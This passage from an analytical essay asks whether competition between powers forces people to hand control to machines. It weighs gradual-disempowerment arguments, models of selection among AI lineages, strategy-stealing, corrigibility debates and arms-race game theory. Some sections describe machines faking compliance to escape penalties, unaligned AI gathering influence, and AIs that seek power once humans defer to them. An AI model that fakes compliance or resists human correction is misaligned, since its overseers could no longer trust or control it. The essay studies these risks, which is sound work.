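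Christiano and Critch were partly answering different questions. Christiano's shareholders are rich, and their machines serve their values, but the shareholders are in charge only if they can still change what the machines do. Critch's board gives up that power, though nothing in the story requires it to give up all of it. A board could meet its automated executive once a year to revise the firm's aims, which would barely slow the firm. It could let the machines compete freely in between and decide later what to do with the gains, an approach related to what alignment researchers call strategy-stealing. The production web threatens this arrangement only if the executive makes commitments within the year that the board can't undo.

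The scenario also assumes that firms made only of machines would beat firms that contain people. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models when this would happen. In its example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, so a weakness in either skill holds it back. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5. A machine that scored 4 at both would be more competent than any of these people alone but less competent than the team.

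Machines have to cross a different threshold to take over whole industries. Human firms stop growing because colleagues lose information and pursue their own interests, and in the model this gives each firm a best size. If machines coordinated so well that each added machine made the others more productive, without limit, an all-machine firm could keep expanding, and human firms could lose their market suddenly. Where machines instead replace workers inside mixed firms, human employment changes gradually. Imas and colleagues think that current AI agents still coordinate poorly, which would help explain why large advances in ability have so far changed the economy relatively little. Their scenarios are not forecasts and concern work rather than final authority, but they undermine the assumption of a constant g. A bloc that keeps people in its firms might see no gap for years, and then a large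 one might open quickly.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Critch's scenario covers companies. Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to culture and the state, and argue that people could lose influence over all three without any machine seeking power. They say people keep institutions working for them explicitly, through votes, boycotts and purchases, and also implicitly, which is easier to overlook, because institutions need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects and keep them fairly content.

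Full automation would remove that reason. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would need neither its citizens' labour nor their advice. Pressure in one institution would also spread to the others. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of the profits on lobbying against rules to protect those people, and weaker rules would let the companies replace more of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and argue that those who resist automation will eventually lose their places to those who don't. A bloc might therefore abandon biological control because its own companies and ministries were competing with each other, even if it faced no competition from a foreign rival.

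The case rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a related effect in individuals. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, borrowed value judgements or actions at odds with the user's own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users may have changed. Users also rated the moderate or severe cases above average. Such people are handing over decisions because they like the result, with no rival forcing them to. The study did not examine governments or companies, so it cannot confirm the larger theory, although Sharma and colleagues suggest that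 teams of people and AI that express distorted values might still outcompete people working alone.

The most direct challenge is economic. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people would stop earning wages but questions why they would stop owning things. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition gives owners a reason to let machines manage their wealth unsupervised, but no obvious reason to give that wealth away to the machines. Even if machines did earn wages, cheap copying could drive those wages down to the cost of running the machines, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. The paper's expectation is that power will become concentrated among a few people rather than be lost by humans altogether. Its guess is that all humans losing power to machines that do what they are told is about ten times less likely than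 either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This reply weakens the argument that competition ends biological control, since a few dozen human owners and officials would still be biological beings in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that such a small group could probably coordinate, because its members would deal with one another repeatedly and truthful machines could warn them if they were about to lose everything.

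The reply is less persuasive on ownership. Shares have value because states enforce ownership, and the theory the reply criticizes predicts that states will lose their reasons to serve human owners. The reply also describes a scenario that its writer found more convincing than expected. About twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, and people who hand more over to AI gain on those who hold back and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Sceptics use AI less, found fewer companies and become a shrinking minority. Competition thus selects among people's opinions, and agreement among a handful of leaders could not easily stop it.

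Another criticism is that the gradual scenarios share an assumption, sometimes unstated, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). If progress stalled while people were still useful, the implicit protection would remain.

### When rewarding helpful machines is a public good

None of these arguments establishes how strong the pressure must be before humans lose influence. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) answers this mathematically for one kind of influence, the power to decide which machines recover from a failure.

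Their model divides AI into *lineages*, groups of AI instances that share a policy, such as all the copies of one model family. In each training and deployment cycle, an instance either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or spends everything on its own replication, which they call self-directed behaviour. With probability p, a shock such as a flaw in shared software then hits every instance in the lineage. Afterwards, people repair an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people direct their help. The lineage can also repair itself, and a is its capacity to do so as a fraction of people's capacity.

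Helping people costs a lineage growth in normal times and protects it after a shock. Because growth compounds, a lineage that loses nearly everything once may never catch up, so it can pay to accept slower growth as insurance. Natural selection then favours lineages in which a certain share f of actions is aligned. If people offer repairs but no other rewards, and s is above one half,

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

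with f set to zero if the result is negative and to one if it is above one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what the lineage gets without paying for it, through people's mistakes and its own repairs.

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a shock comes in 2% of cycles and helping people costs 10% of an instance's resources. The formula then gives these aligned shares:

| Accuracy of human help (s) | No self-repair (a = 0) | a = 0.1 | a = 0.2 |
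|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, selection favours no aligned behaviour if accuracy is below about 85.5%, even among machines that cannot repair themselves. Once machines can repair themselves about a fifth as well as people can, selection favours no aligned behaviour at any level of accuracy. Machines can therefore stop having a reason to be useful before they match human abilities.

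The machines could cross the second threshold in two ways. A lineage could put resources into repairing itself, and if doing so protects it more than helping people does, selection abruptly switches to favoring self-repair. Or the machines could multiply. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair, each machine gets less of it as numbers grow, so the value of human help falls even if the technology never changes.

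People can also fail to hold up their side. Someone has to find out which machines are helpful and direct repairs to them, which takes effort. The benefits of helpful machines may reach everybody, including those who made no effort. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who direct their help carefully and those who help at random, and let the two kinds multiply at different rates. The careful kind does better only if

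(private share of the benefit) × (influence of AI on human growth) × f × (benefit of aligned behaviour) > cost of being careful

If everyone shares the benefit equally, careful people keep no private share of it and die out, however valuable their service is to people as a whole. As they disappear, accuracy falls, machines stop helping, and the remaining careful people get even less in return. If careful people keep some private benefit, they can survive, but only above a critical number. In the example, even if every careful person judged perfectly and machines could not repair themselves, about 71% of people would have to be careful before selection favoured any aligned behaviour.

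Self-directed machines do harm in the model, so some aligned behaviour might still not be enough for humans to survive. In 400,000 random draws from illustrative ranges of the parameters, the aligned share was high enough in only 2.4%. When people also rewarded aligned machines in normal times, with a bonus worth 20% of an instance's yield, the figure rose to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao stress that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, because nobody knows the true ranges.

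The part about people is the weakest. It treats carefulness as a heritable trait that spreads through differences in population growth, which takes many generations of 25 to 30 years. Societies change their laws and habits much faster than that, in either direction. Selection among machines could be slow too. In simulations with 50 machine generations to each human one, lineages typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,350 years, to come close to the share that selection favoured. The free-rider problem does not depend on heredity, though. A company that tests its AI supplier thoroughly pays for the tests, and its competitors also benefit from the better product.

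### What a singleton would change

A singleton could solve that problem in the usual way, by taxing everyone to pay for the testing. It could also require machines to keep relying on humans for repairs, and limit their numbers. These rules are costly, and a power with rivals would be reluctant to adopt them alone, since in a war it would want machines that can repair themselves. To that extent the model supports Premise 3, that only a singleton can end the competition.

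But any government can tackle free riding among its citizens. A singleton has a special advantage only where the benefits of careful testing, or the harm from self-directed machines, cross borders. Even there, the model requires only a rule that covers everyone concerned, whether one agency imposes it or several agree on it.

A singleton also wouldn't make people better judges of machines. Lo and Zhao separately consider people who restrict the replication of any machine they judge to be self-directed. In their example, people misjudge one machine in ten, and genuine compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a machine's replication. Below that range, self-direction does better. Above it, faking compliance does best, because an honest machine still risks a mistaken penalty and a good impostor doesn't. A singleton strong enough to impose very heavy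 penalties could therefore produce a world of impostors. It would also make the same mistake everywhere, with no differently governed country to compare itself with.

Lo and Zhao also ask whether people would keep the skills that control requires. Suppose that managing without AI reduces people's reproduction by 30%, and that in 3% of generations AI fails and only independent people reproduce. Selection then favours independence in only 10% of cases, the ratio of 3% to 30%. As AI becomes safer, less independence survives. Lo and Zhao conclude that institutions may have to preserve more independence than individuals would choose. A singleton could bear the loss, but nobody outside it would be there to punish it for neglecting the job.

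### How much slack rich societies have

Customs that seem to reduce a country's competitiveness are common, though they would already be rare if competition were as harsh as in these models. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels although nuclear power is generally safer, and Assadi argues that this probably makes them somewhat less competitive. Rich countries also keep weekends, long retirements and slow criminal trials. Some of these may pay for themselves, since rested workers make fewer mistakes and fair courts attract investment. It is hard to believe that all of them do, yet no country has conquered or bought out the others by abolishing them.

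A society that produces more than it needs can also use the surplus to keep people in charge. Suppose growth depends on how much a bloc invests and how productive that investment is. A bloc that loses 10% of its productivity by keeping people in its decisions can match its rival's growth by investing 22.2% of its output instead of 20%. Its citizens consume a little less and keep their authority. This works until the rival also raises its investment. If both end up investing nearly everything they produce, the less productive bloc can no longer make up the difference by cutting consumption.

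Assadi offers two reasons to think that present slack is temporary. First, if a given stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it back towards subsistence. Second, competition now has too little time to work because technology changes so rapidly that the practices suited to one generation of it are obsolete before they have spread. If technology ever stopped changing, selection could act on the same differences for thousands of years. Both arguments concern a distant future, and a society that limited its population could escape the first.

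In the nearer term, human habits may hold back the automated bloc as well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but human and organizational change to set the pace of transformation. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. On this view, g would stay small for a long time because every bloc would be waiting for the same kinds of people and procedures.

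Delays protect biological control only while no bloc can remove them. Kapoor and colleagues themselves ask whether drug testing could become faster, and a bloc that sped it up would gain on those that hadn't tried. Such delays also offer the least protection in war. A treasury can tolerate slow growth for decades, but a general who expects an automated attack within minutes can't wait, and may hand the decision to fire to an automated system even in a country where people still decide everything else.

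## Looking for ways to compete or hold out without replacing them

A country can keep voting even if its generals must act before a vote could be held. It could let machines trade and fight at full speed while its people decide how to use the gains. Or it could stop trying to match its rivals and make itself too remote or too dangerous to attack. A country could try either course on its own, without a treaty or a world authority, so the argument for a singleton fails if either would work.

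### Competing through machines

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the main reason to think that a power could compete this way. Suppose AI systems with their own aims control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, split equally among 99 groups, each served by AI that does what the group wants. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does, each of the 100 competitors can expect to end up with 1% of the influence, so people as a whole keep their 99%. Christiano credits this symmetry argument to Jessica Taylor.

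The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power whose use they can decide later. The name comes from game theory, in which a player "steals" a strategy by using one that was open to the opponent, with no need to spy on the opponent's plans. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and a machine that works for a city council would both start by earning money, buying computers and guarding them, and would differ only in who got the money.

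This approach could succeed even if people's own work became worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, expects biological labour to become wildly uncompetitive with machines, but argues that human values could still compete if machines worked for people, as a hired security guard works for a parent. For biological beings to stay in charge, they must also be able to dismiss the machines.

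Under this argument, each group can also expect to keep only the share it started with. A country with 5% of the world's resources can hope to keep 5%, which may not be enough to stop an invasion. Christiano points out that a majority need not copy a dangerous minority, because it can stop the minority instead. That is reassuring if people hold 99% of everything and act together, but if one country keeps its people in charge after most others have automated, the automated countries are the majority.

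### Where the matching fails

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden traces most of them to a few causes: some goals are easier to pursue than others, rivals can destroy resources as well as divide them, and people care about things besides influence, including staying alive.

Christiano considers imperfect alignment the most important. If every very capable AI inevitably wanted to make paperclips, building one would serve only people who wanted paperclips. A milder version of the problem arises if developers can train machines well only for goals that are easy to check. A power can measure whether its machines are raising steel output, but it is much harder to check whether they are keeping its citizens well informed and able to overrule them, so machines may serve a power with the second goal less well. If that slows its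 growth, the loss compounds as in the growth-gap calculation.

People's bodies are another weakness. A machine that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people live on, and people could not threaten it in the same way. Christiano notes that machines might instead be more vulnerable than people, since they depend on complicated infrastructure of their own. As an extreme measure, he thinks people could go into cold storage and be revived later, though he doubts this will ever be necessary. Cold storage might preserve their values, but biological control would lapse in the meantime and would return only if the machines revived the right people and then obeyed them.

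An enemy could also leave people alive and change what they want. If an AI acts on whatever one person wants, then manipulating that person redirects all the resources the AI controls. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano doubts that they would put up with it. He also worries that it might be easier to convert people to a crude ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to anything subtler, and that supporters of the subtler view could not copy that advantage.

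Threats can favour whichever side has less to lose. In Christiano's example, agents with 1% of the world's resources threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. Suppose the smaller side can only start a war with a 10% chance of destroying everything. In that war, the larger side would lose 9.9 percentage points on average and the smaller side 0.1. If both sides care only about their expected resources, the larger side would do better to hand over nine points than to let the war happen. It can't use the same tactic, because it would risk 9.9 points to endanger the smaller side's 0.1. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is, but could imagine it being a big one.

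Finally, people spend most of what they have on living. If the unaligned AI invests all of its 1% in future influence while people invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment. A majority could tax savers to win some of this back, but only a government with authority over the AI could collect the tax. Scruples can also put people at a disadvantage. Carlsmith mentions rivals willing to lie, steal or use methods that cause great suffering, and adds that the need to protect "frail biological humans" may be a unique vulnerability.

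Christiano concludes that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to act on. That is a reasonable position on how much total influence human values will have. It gives less reason to expect biological beings to stay in control, because several of these failures come from depending on living people, who can fall ill, change their minds or want time off. A group could avoid some of these failures by writing its values into machines and letting them carry on without it, but that would be full automation.

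### Whether obedient machines can plan far enough ahead

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. Christiano wants AI to be corrigible, which means that people can correct it and that it follows its users' short-term wishes instead of pursuing its own long-term goal. An unaligned AI can plan decades ahead with more than human skill. Dai argued that a corrigible AI would lose to it, because people make mistakes about what will matter later and the corrigible AI would defer to those mistakes.

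Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman machine. The human player can see that the opponent is gaining better positions but can't tell how to do the same. The only remedy is to hand every move to another machine that plays directly to win, because a player who insists on approving moves will lose.

Christiano replied that he had in mind much broader wishes than "Start a car company", closer to a request to make money and ensure that the user stayed in control of the company and its profits. A machine with those instructions could use all its rivals' knowledge about which resources were worth having. Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing had described far narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" to mean narrow wishes when arguing that the machines were safe,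 and broad ones when arguing that they could compete. Christiano said the narrow versions described steps in training, and that the AI people eventually used would be far more capable.

A broad instruction partly answers the chess example. A player who lets a machine choose every move can still decide whether to play and what to do with the prize. But in a war or an economy, people also care about the moves. The machine's best plan might be to starve a neighbouring country's cities, or to make its own country depend on a factory that nobody can switch off. People could forbid such methods in advance, but only the ones they thought of, and doing so would make the machine somewhat less competitive. Broader instructions help the machine compete, but they also mean that people find out about more of its decisions only afterwards.

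### Separating deliberation from competition

Christiano has since developed this idea into a proposal to separate deliberation from competition. Deliberation is the slow process of learning, arguing and working out what to want, and competition includes making money, campaigning and fighting wars. In his example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an edge. Instead, each could leave the competition to AI systems, which would earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owner safe. Once Alice and Bob knew what they wanted, they would tell the AI systems how to use what they had won.

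This could eliminate almost all the efficiency lost by keeping people in charge, because the machines never have to wait for the deliberation to finish. It works only if the competition doesn't interfere with the deliberation, but Alice has a reason to mislead Bob while they talk and to make herself smarter faster than he does. Competition can also raise questions that the machines can't answer from their instructions. If a rival offers to merge the two powers' armies, or invents a way to copy minds, Alice's machines need to know what she thinks about it, and she may need years to work that out.

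Christiano himself has mixed feelings about removing the pressure to compete, because that pressure currently weeds out some bad habits of thought. Without it, a community that reasoned badly but had excellent machines could keep its resources for ever and spend them on projects that nobody would like on reflection.

The time available may also be short. Christiano imagined living people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps for a generation, but conceded that this might be unrealistic. His best guess, held without much confidence, was that some people would deliberate for years or decades, protected from a huge competitive loss by agreements that others had reached quickly beforehand. If he is right, the proposal depends partly on cooperation between rivals, and a power that tried it alone would lack that protection.

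### Taking back what the machines have won

If machines work 100 times faster than people, they could do a thousand years of human work in the ten years people spend deliberating. Once people reached a decision, they would find industries, weapons and contracts that none of them had designed. They might still legally own everything but have no idea how to change it.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that owners already struggle to control their companies. Managers know their firm well and concentrate on it, while investors spread their attention over many firms and can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would be faster and better informed, and would work in industries their owners barely understood, so people could lose practical control long before they lost their shares. The essay compares these owners to the landed aristocracy,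 which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system but lost its dominance within one or two centuries.

The essay also argues that the original owners would gradually lose their ownership. If 1% of their share passes to independent AI systems in each round of investment, it falls to half its original size after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. This part of the argument depends on machines keeping wealth for themselves, which Christiano's aligned machines would not do. The essay also states that there is little economic reason to build such wealth-keeping machines, and recommends preventing them from arising at all. The comparison with the aristocracy is imperfect for the same reason, since industrialists had their own interests and no duty to turn their factories over to aristocrats. The problem of ignorant owners is more general because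 it arises even with obedient managers, who can't carry out instructions that the owners don't know how to give.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a successful handover in which AIs might do almost all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. They would stay answerable to some group of humans, who would still make the long-run choices, such as how to govern Earth. The essay recommends handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable ones are harder to align. It tentatively puts the chance that AIs with a good start would manage the risks above 90%, given a lead over rivals of about a month. But it defines full deference as a state in which humans would be in trouble if the AIs turned out to be seeking power for themselves. Humans could then take decisions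 back only as long as the AIs continued to let them.

A power could test that willingness by occasionally taking back some decisions and seeing what happened. The tests would slow it down, and machines that behaved well in a small trial might not do so when everything was at stake, but the tests would still show whether anyone remembered how to do the work.

Even if their machines obey perfectly, people face a problem of timing. If they take back day-to-day decisions while rivals are still competing, they bring back the delays they delegated to avoid. They can safely change what their machines are working towards, as long as the new aim doesn't weaken them, but they have to use most of their flexible influence to stay competitive. To use it freely, they need the competition to end or a position from which they can ignore it. Assadi describes a group that competes hard at first and turns to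 its own values once it is safe from its adversaries. Such a group would still eventually need a strong defensive advantage.

### Out of reach in the Andaman Islands

A strong defensive advantage does not always require weapons. Assadi gives the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, in the Bay of Bengal, as a possible example. They kept their way of life for thousands of years after farmers had taken over most of the good land in Asia.

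Distance was probably only part of what protected the islanders. Sailors were crossing the Bay of Bengal more than a thousand years ago, and Arab travellers wrote about the islanders in the ninth century. Most ships that could land there had no reason to stay, and the islanders' reputation for killing strangers discouraged visits. Regular shipping changed this because it made the islands useful. The British wanted a harbour and, after the Indian rebellion of 1857, a remote prison, so they founded a penal colony in 1858. The islanders attacked it and lost, and measles, syphilis and other introduced diseases then killed most of the people on the main islands.

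The people of North Sentinel Island, in the same group, still live by hunting and gathering, and still drive off visitors with bows and arrows. India could easily land there, but it forbids anyone to approach, largely to protect the islanders from disease. They keep control of their own affairs because a far stronger neighbour has decided to leave them alone, which protects them less dependably than distance did. A society that kept slow biological beings in charge might survive among automated powers in the same way, as long as none of those powers wanted its land or decided to stop leaving it alone.

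### Tokugawa Japan

Japan was much better able to defend itself. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who came to power in 1603 after more than a century of civil war, restricted gun-making and watched the regional lords closely. In the 1630s they forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. Dutch and Chinese merchants could trade only at Nagasaki, although some domains kept links with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu to the north. The country then had more than two centuries of almost unbroken peace.

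In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin presented Tokugawa Japan as a society that had mastered the gun and chosen to go back to the sword. That would be excellent evidence that a power can renounce a military advantage and survive, but later historians have doubted his account. David Howell has shown that guns remained common in Tokugawa villages, where farmers used them against wild boar and deer. The lords also kept guns in their arsenals. Japan did stop improving its guns, and its soldiers still had matchlocks when Western armies had moved on to much better weapons. Peace explains this at least as well as any decision to disarm, since nobody inside the country was building anything better.

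The isolation ended in July 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy brought four warships, two of them steamers, into the bay below the capital. He returned the next year with a larger fleet and obtained a treaty that opened two ports. Within months of his first visit, the shogunate lifted its ban on building large ships. The shogunate fell in 1868, and the new government copied Western armies, factories and schools as fast as it could. Japan stayed independent by giving up much of what isolation had protected, which is the first of the two outcomes Premise 2 predicts for a power that falls behind.

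Under the shoguns, no Japanese lord could gain by arming faster than the others, because the shogunate would punish him. Within Japan, this was close to a singleton. But unity removed only domestic rivals, and with them most of the pressure to keep Japanese weapons up to date. Japan could therefore fall behind the outside world for two centuries without any battle to reveal the gap. In the 1640s, Europeans could hardly have conquered a distant country with huge armies of experienced soldiers. By the 1850s, steamships had made the journey easier, American whalers and merchants wanted ports in the region, and Japan had little ability to refuse them.

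Any authority that governs less than the whole area from which an attack could come has the same weakness. Even if a continent united, banned the automation of high office and enforced the ban perfectly, a rival across the ocean could still overturn the arrangement. To keep up with that rival's weapons, the continent would have to automate the functions that the ban was meant to protect. The shoguns had two centuries, but a continent facing machines that improve every few months might have much less time.

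### North Korea and the use of threats

A richer power does not always absorb a poorer one. North Korea has survived for decades even though its rivals can reach it in minutes. South Korea has about twice as many people, and its central bank estimates that the North's economy is roughly a sixtieth the size of the South's. The South's military budget is larger than the North's entire economic output.

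North Korea has survived partly by using the kind of threat that Christiano worried about. Its rulers could not expect to win a war, but they could do terrible damage to a neighbour with far more to lose. Long before its first nuclear test in 2006, the North had enough artillery near the border to bombard the Seoul area. A small, reckless power can use such threats to extort a large one, but a small power with slow rulers can also use them to resist being absorbed. A country that keeps people in charge could in principle do this against automated rivals, provided those rivals had something to lose and believed the threat.

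Besides the threat, Chinese support helped save North Korea. China sent an army to rescue it in 1950 and still accounts for most of its trade. South Korean restraint also comes partly from dread of the expense of absorbing a very poor country. Holding out has done North Koreans appalling harm. By American estimates, the state spends about a fifth of its output on the military, and a famine in the 1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Assadi warns that people who rely on a defensive advantage might have to give up present consumption for benefits far in the future, a sacrifice North Koreans have made without being given a choice.

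Unlike Tokugawa Japan, North Korea did not let its main weapons fall behind. It put scarce money and talent into bombs and missiles, the part of the competition that mattered most to its survival. Its rulers also share the shoguns' fear of foreign ideas and punish people for watching South Korean television. Christiano thought people would refuse this kind of isolation as a defence against manipulation. But both governments imposed it by force, which suggests that a power could adopt this defence, though perhaps most people would not want to live under it.

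Deterrence may suit slow decision-makers because retaliation does not have to be quick. A country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike could spend a week deciding whether to retaliate, and an attacker would still have to fear that it would. This depends on weapons that a faster enemy can't find or disable, and on a chain of command that still works after a week. Automated rivals would have strong reasons to look for ways to defeat both. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers contests between hostile AI powerful enough to take over the world and aligned AI built to stop it. It finds that the balance between offence and defence varies by domain, and it favours several layers of imperfect defences. It leaves the overall balance uncertain, so hostile AI might remain a danger even if developers solved alignment.

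A state that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has a strong reason to stop making retaliation depend on their decision. In 2022 North Korea adopted a law under which an attack that endangers its nuclear command must bring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". The law does not require a machine to give the order, and officers could launch the strike on instructions given in advance. Either way, it removes the chance to deliberate after such an attack, even in a state that tries hard to keep every important decision in one man's hands.

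## Asking whether independent powers could bind one another

A state that automates its nuclear retaliation gives its rivals a reason to automate theirs, even though all of them might prefer to have people give the launch order. If rivals could agree to hold back and trust one another to do so, a civilization could keep living beings in charge without a single authority. Premise 2 implies that no such agreement would last, because each power does better by breaking it whatever the others do. Whether that is true depends on what each power stands to gain and lose.

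### A game between two powers

Suppose two equally strong powers each choose whether to keep living beings involved in their highest decisions or to automate those decisions. If neither automates, each gets a payoff of 3. If both automate, neither gains an advantage and each gets 2. If only one automates, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

Automation also brings a risk that the machines will stop doing what anyone in the country wants. L, the expected loss from this, reduces the payoff of any power that automates by that amount. The table shows the payoff to the power choosing between the rows.

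| | Rival holds back | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Automate | 4 − L | 2 − L |

If L is less than 1, each power does better by automating, whatever its rival does, because 4 − L is more than 3 and 2 − L is more than 0. Both powers therefore automate and get 2 − L each, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Premise 2 is right in this case.

If L is between 1 and 2, a power does best by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and by automating if it expects its rival to automate. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. If L is more than 2, each power does better to hold back even if the other automates.

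A divided civilization therefore doesn't have to defect. In the trust dilemma, the outcome depends on what each power believes about the other. If q is the probability that the rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 3q on average and automating is worth 2 + 2q − L, so holding back is better when q is more than 2 − L. A power that puts L at 1.9 needs just over 10% confidence that its rival will hold back, while one that puts L at 1.1 needs more than 90%.

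The powers may also disagree about L, in which case a complacent government can start a race that a cautious one joins. If one government thinks its loss would be 0.5, it will automate regardless of what its rival does. The rival may put L at 1.5 and think the risk serious, but it will also automate if it foresees the first government's choice.

L will also change. More reliable machines would lower the expected loss, which could turn a stable agreement back into a prisoner's dilemma. Progress in AI safety might therefore weaken an agreement to keep living beings in charge. Some of L would remain if people valued governing themselves, since no machine can make up for losing self-government, but they would have to value it a great deal to keep L above 1.

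### Who bears the loss

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build AI that can replace people at most cognitive work. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. A cautious country racing against a hasty one has a probability x, less than one half, of being first. If either country hurries, both lose c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is more than c, and a game of trust if it is less. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the dividing line is c = 1.6.

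In this model a country never does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, because it suffers the harm from its rival's haste anyway. The same change to the two-power game would remove the case in which L is above 2. If both powers lose L whenever either automates, a power facing an automated rival gets 2 − L by automating and −L by holding back, so it always automates. Which version is right depends on what goes wrong. A government bears most of the loss itself if its machines mismanage its hospitals, but its neighbours suffer too if its machines start a war.

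*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner of a race to superintelligence has raced instead of pausing for safety. If the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and a small lead in ability nearly decides the race, the paper's formulas imply that both will race when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Both will pause when it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, whether or not they trust each other, and between these thresholds the outcome depends on trust. Uncertainty about what it takes to succeed makes a lead in ability count for less, which lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2 and so favours restraint.

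Roussel and colleagues also find that when one country is ahead, it may pause because it would probably win anyway, while the country behind it races because this is its only chance to overtake. They expect a pause to become harder to sustain as more countries join the race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* offers a simpler threshold. If disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the race becomes a game of trust once the chance of disaster passes 10%. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. It mainly argues against Hunter Ash, who says that a country that held back could not retaliate once its rival had a working superintelligence, so restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. It also quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects any arms-control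 agreement in a tight race to be very unstable because the reward for breaking out would be so great. In Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, risks that accumulate during development could also create the conditions for cooperation.

All these models are about whether to build very capable machines. Countries that had all built them would still have to decide whether to let them rule. Unlike a race, that decision has no end, so rivals could make it again every year and punish a defector the next. Suppose L is 0.5 and the two-power game repeats indefinitely. A power gets 3 a year while both sides keep the agreement. If it defects, it gets 3.5 once and then 1.5 a year, because its rival automates too. It does better to keep the agreement as long as it values next year's payoff at least a quarter as much as this year's. Restraint can therefore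 hold even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that each side notices a defection quickly and survives it.

### Why rivals miss bargains that both would prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war harms both sides and a settlement could give each what it expected to win. Fearon found two convincing answers for rational leaders. Leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent both. They also have commitment problems, because nobody can hold them to a promise once they would benefit from breaking it. Fearon considered a third explanation, that some stakes can't be divided, but Powell (2006) argued that this is also a commitment problem.

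A bargain over automation would face two obstacles. A government knows better than its rivals how much it has automated and how much it fears its own machines. It might also exaggerate that fear to persuade them to hold back, so they would have reason to doubt it even if it were sincere.

Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Repetition doesn't help them, because a dead man can't retaliate. Similarly, no peaceful settlement between states can enforce itself if the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined cost of war. Suppose a state wins 80% of the time if it attacks and 40% if its rival does, and war would cost each side 15% of what is at stake. The advantage is 40 points and the combined cost is 30, so under any settlement at least one side would rather attack.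 Fearon doubts that the advantage has often been this large, and even in 1914 did not find leaders reasoning this way. The advantage might become that large if automated forces could disable slower ones within minutes.

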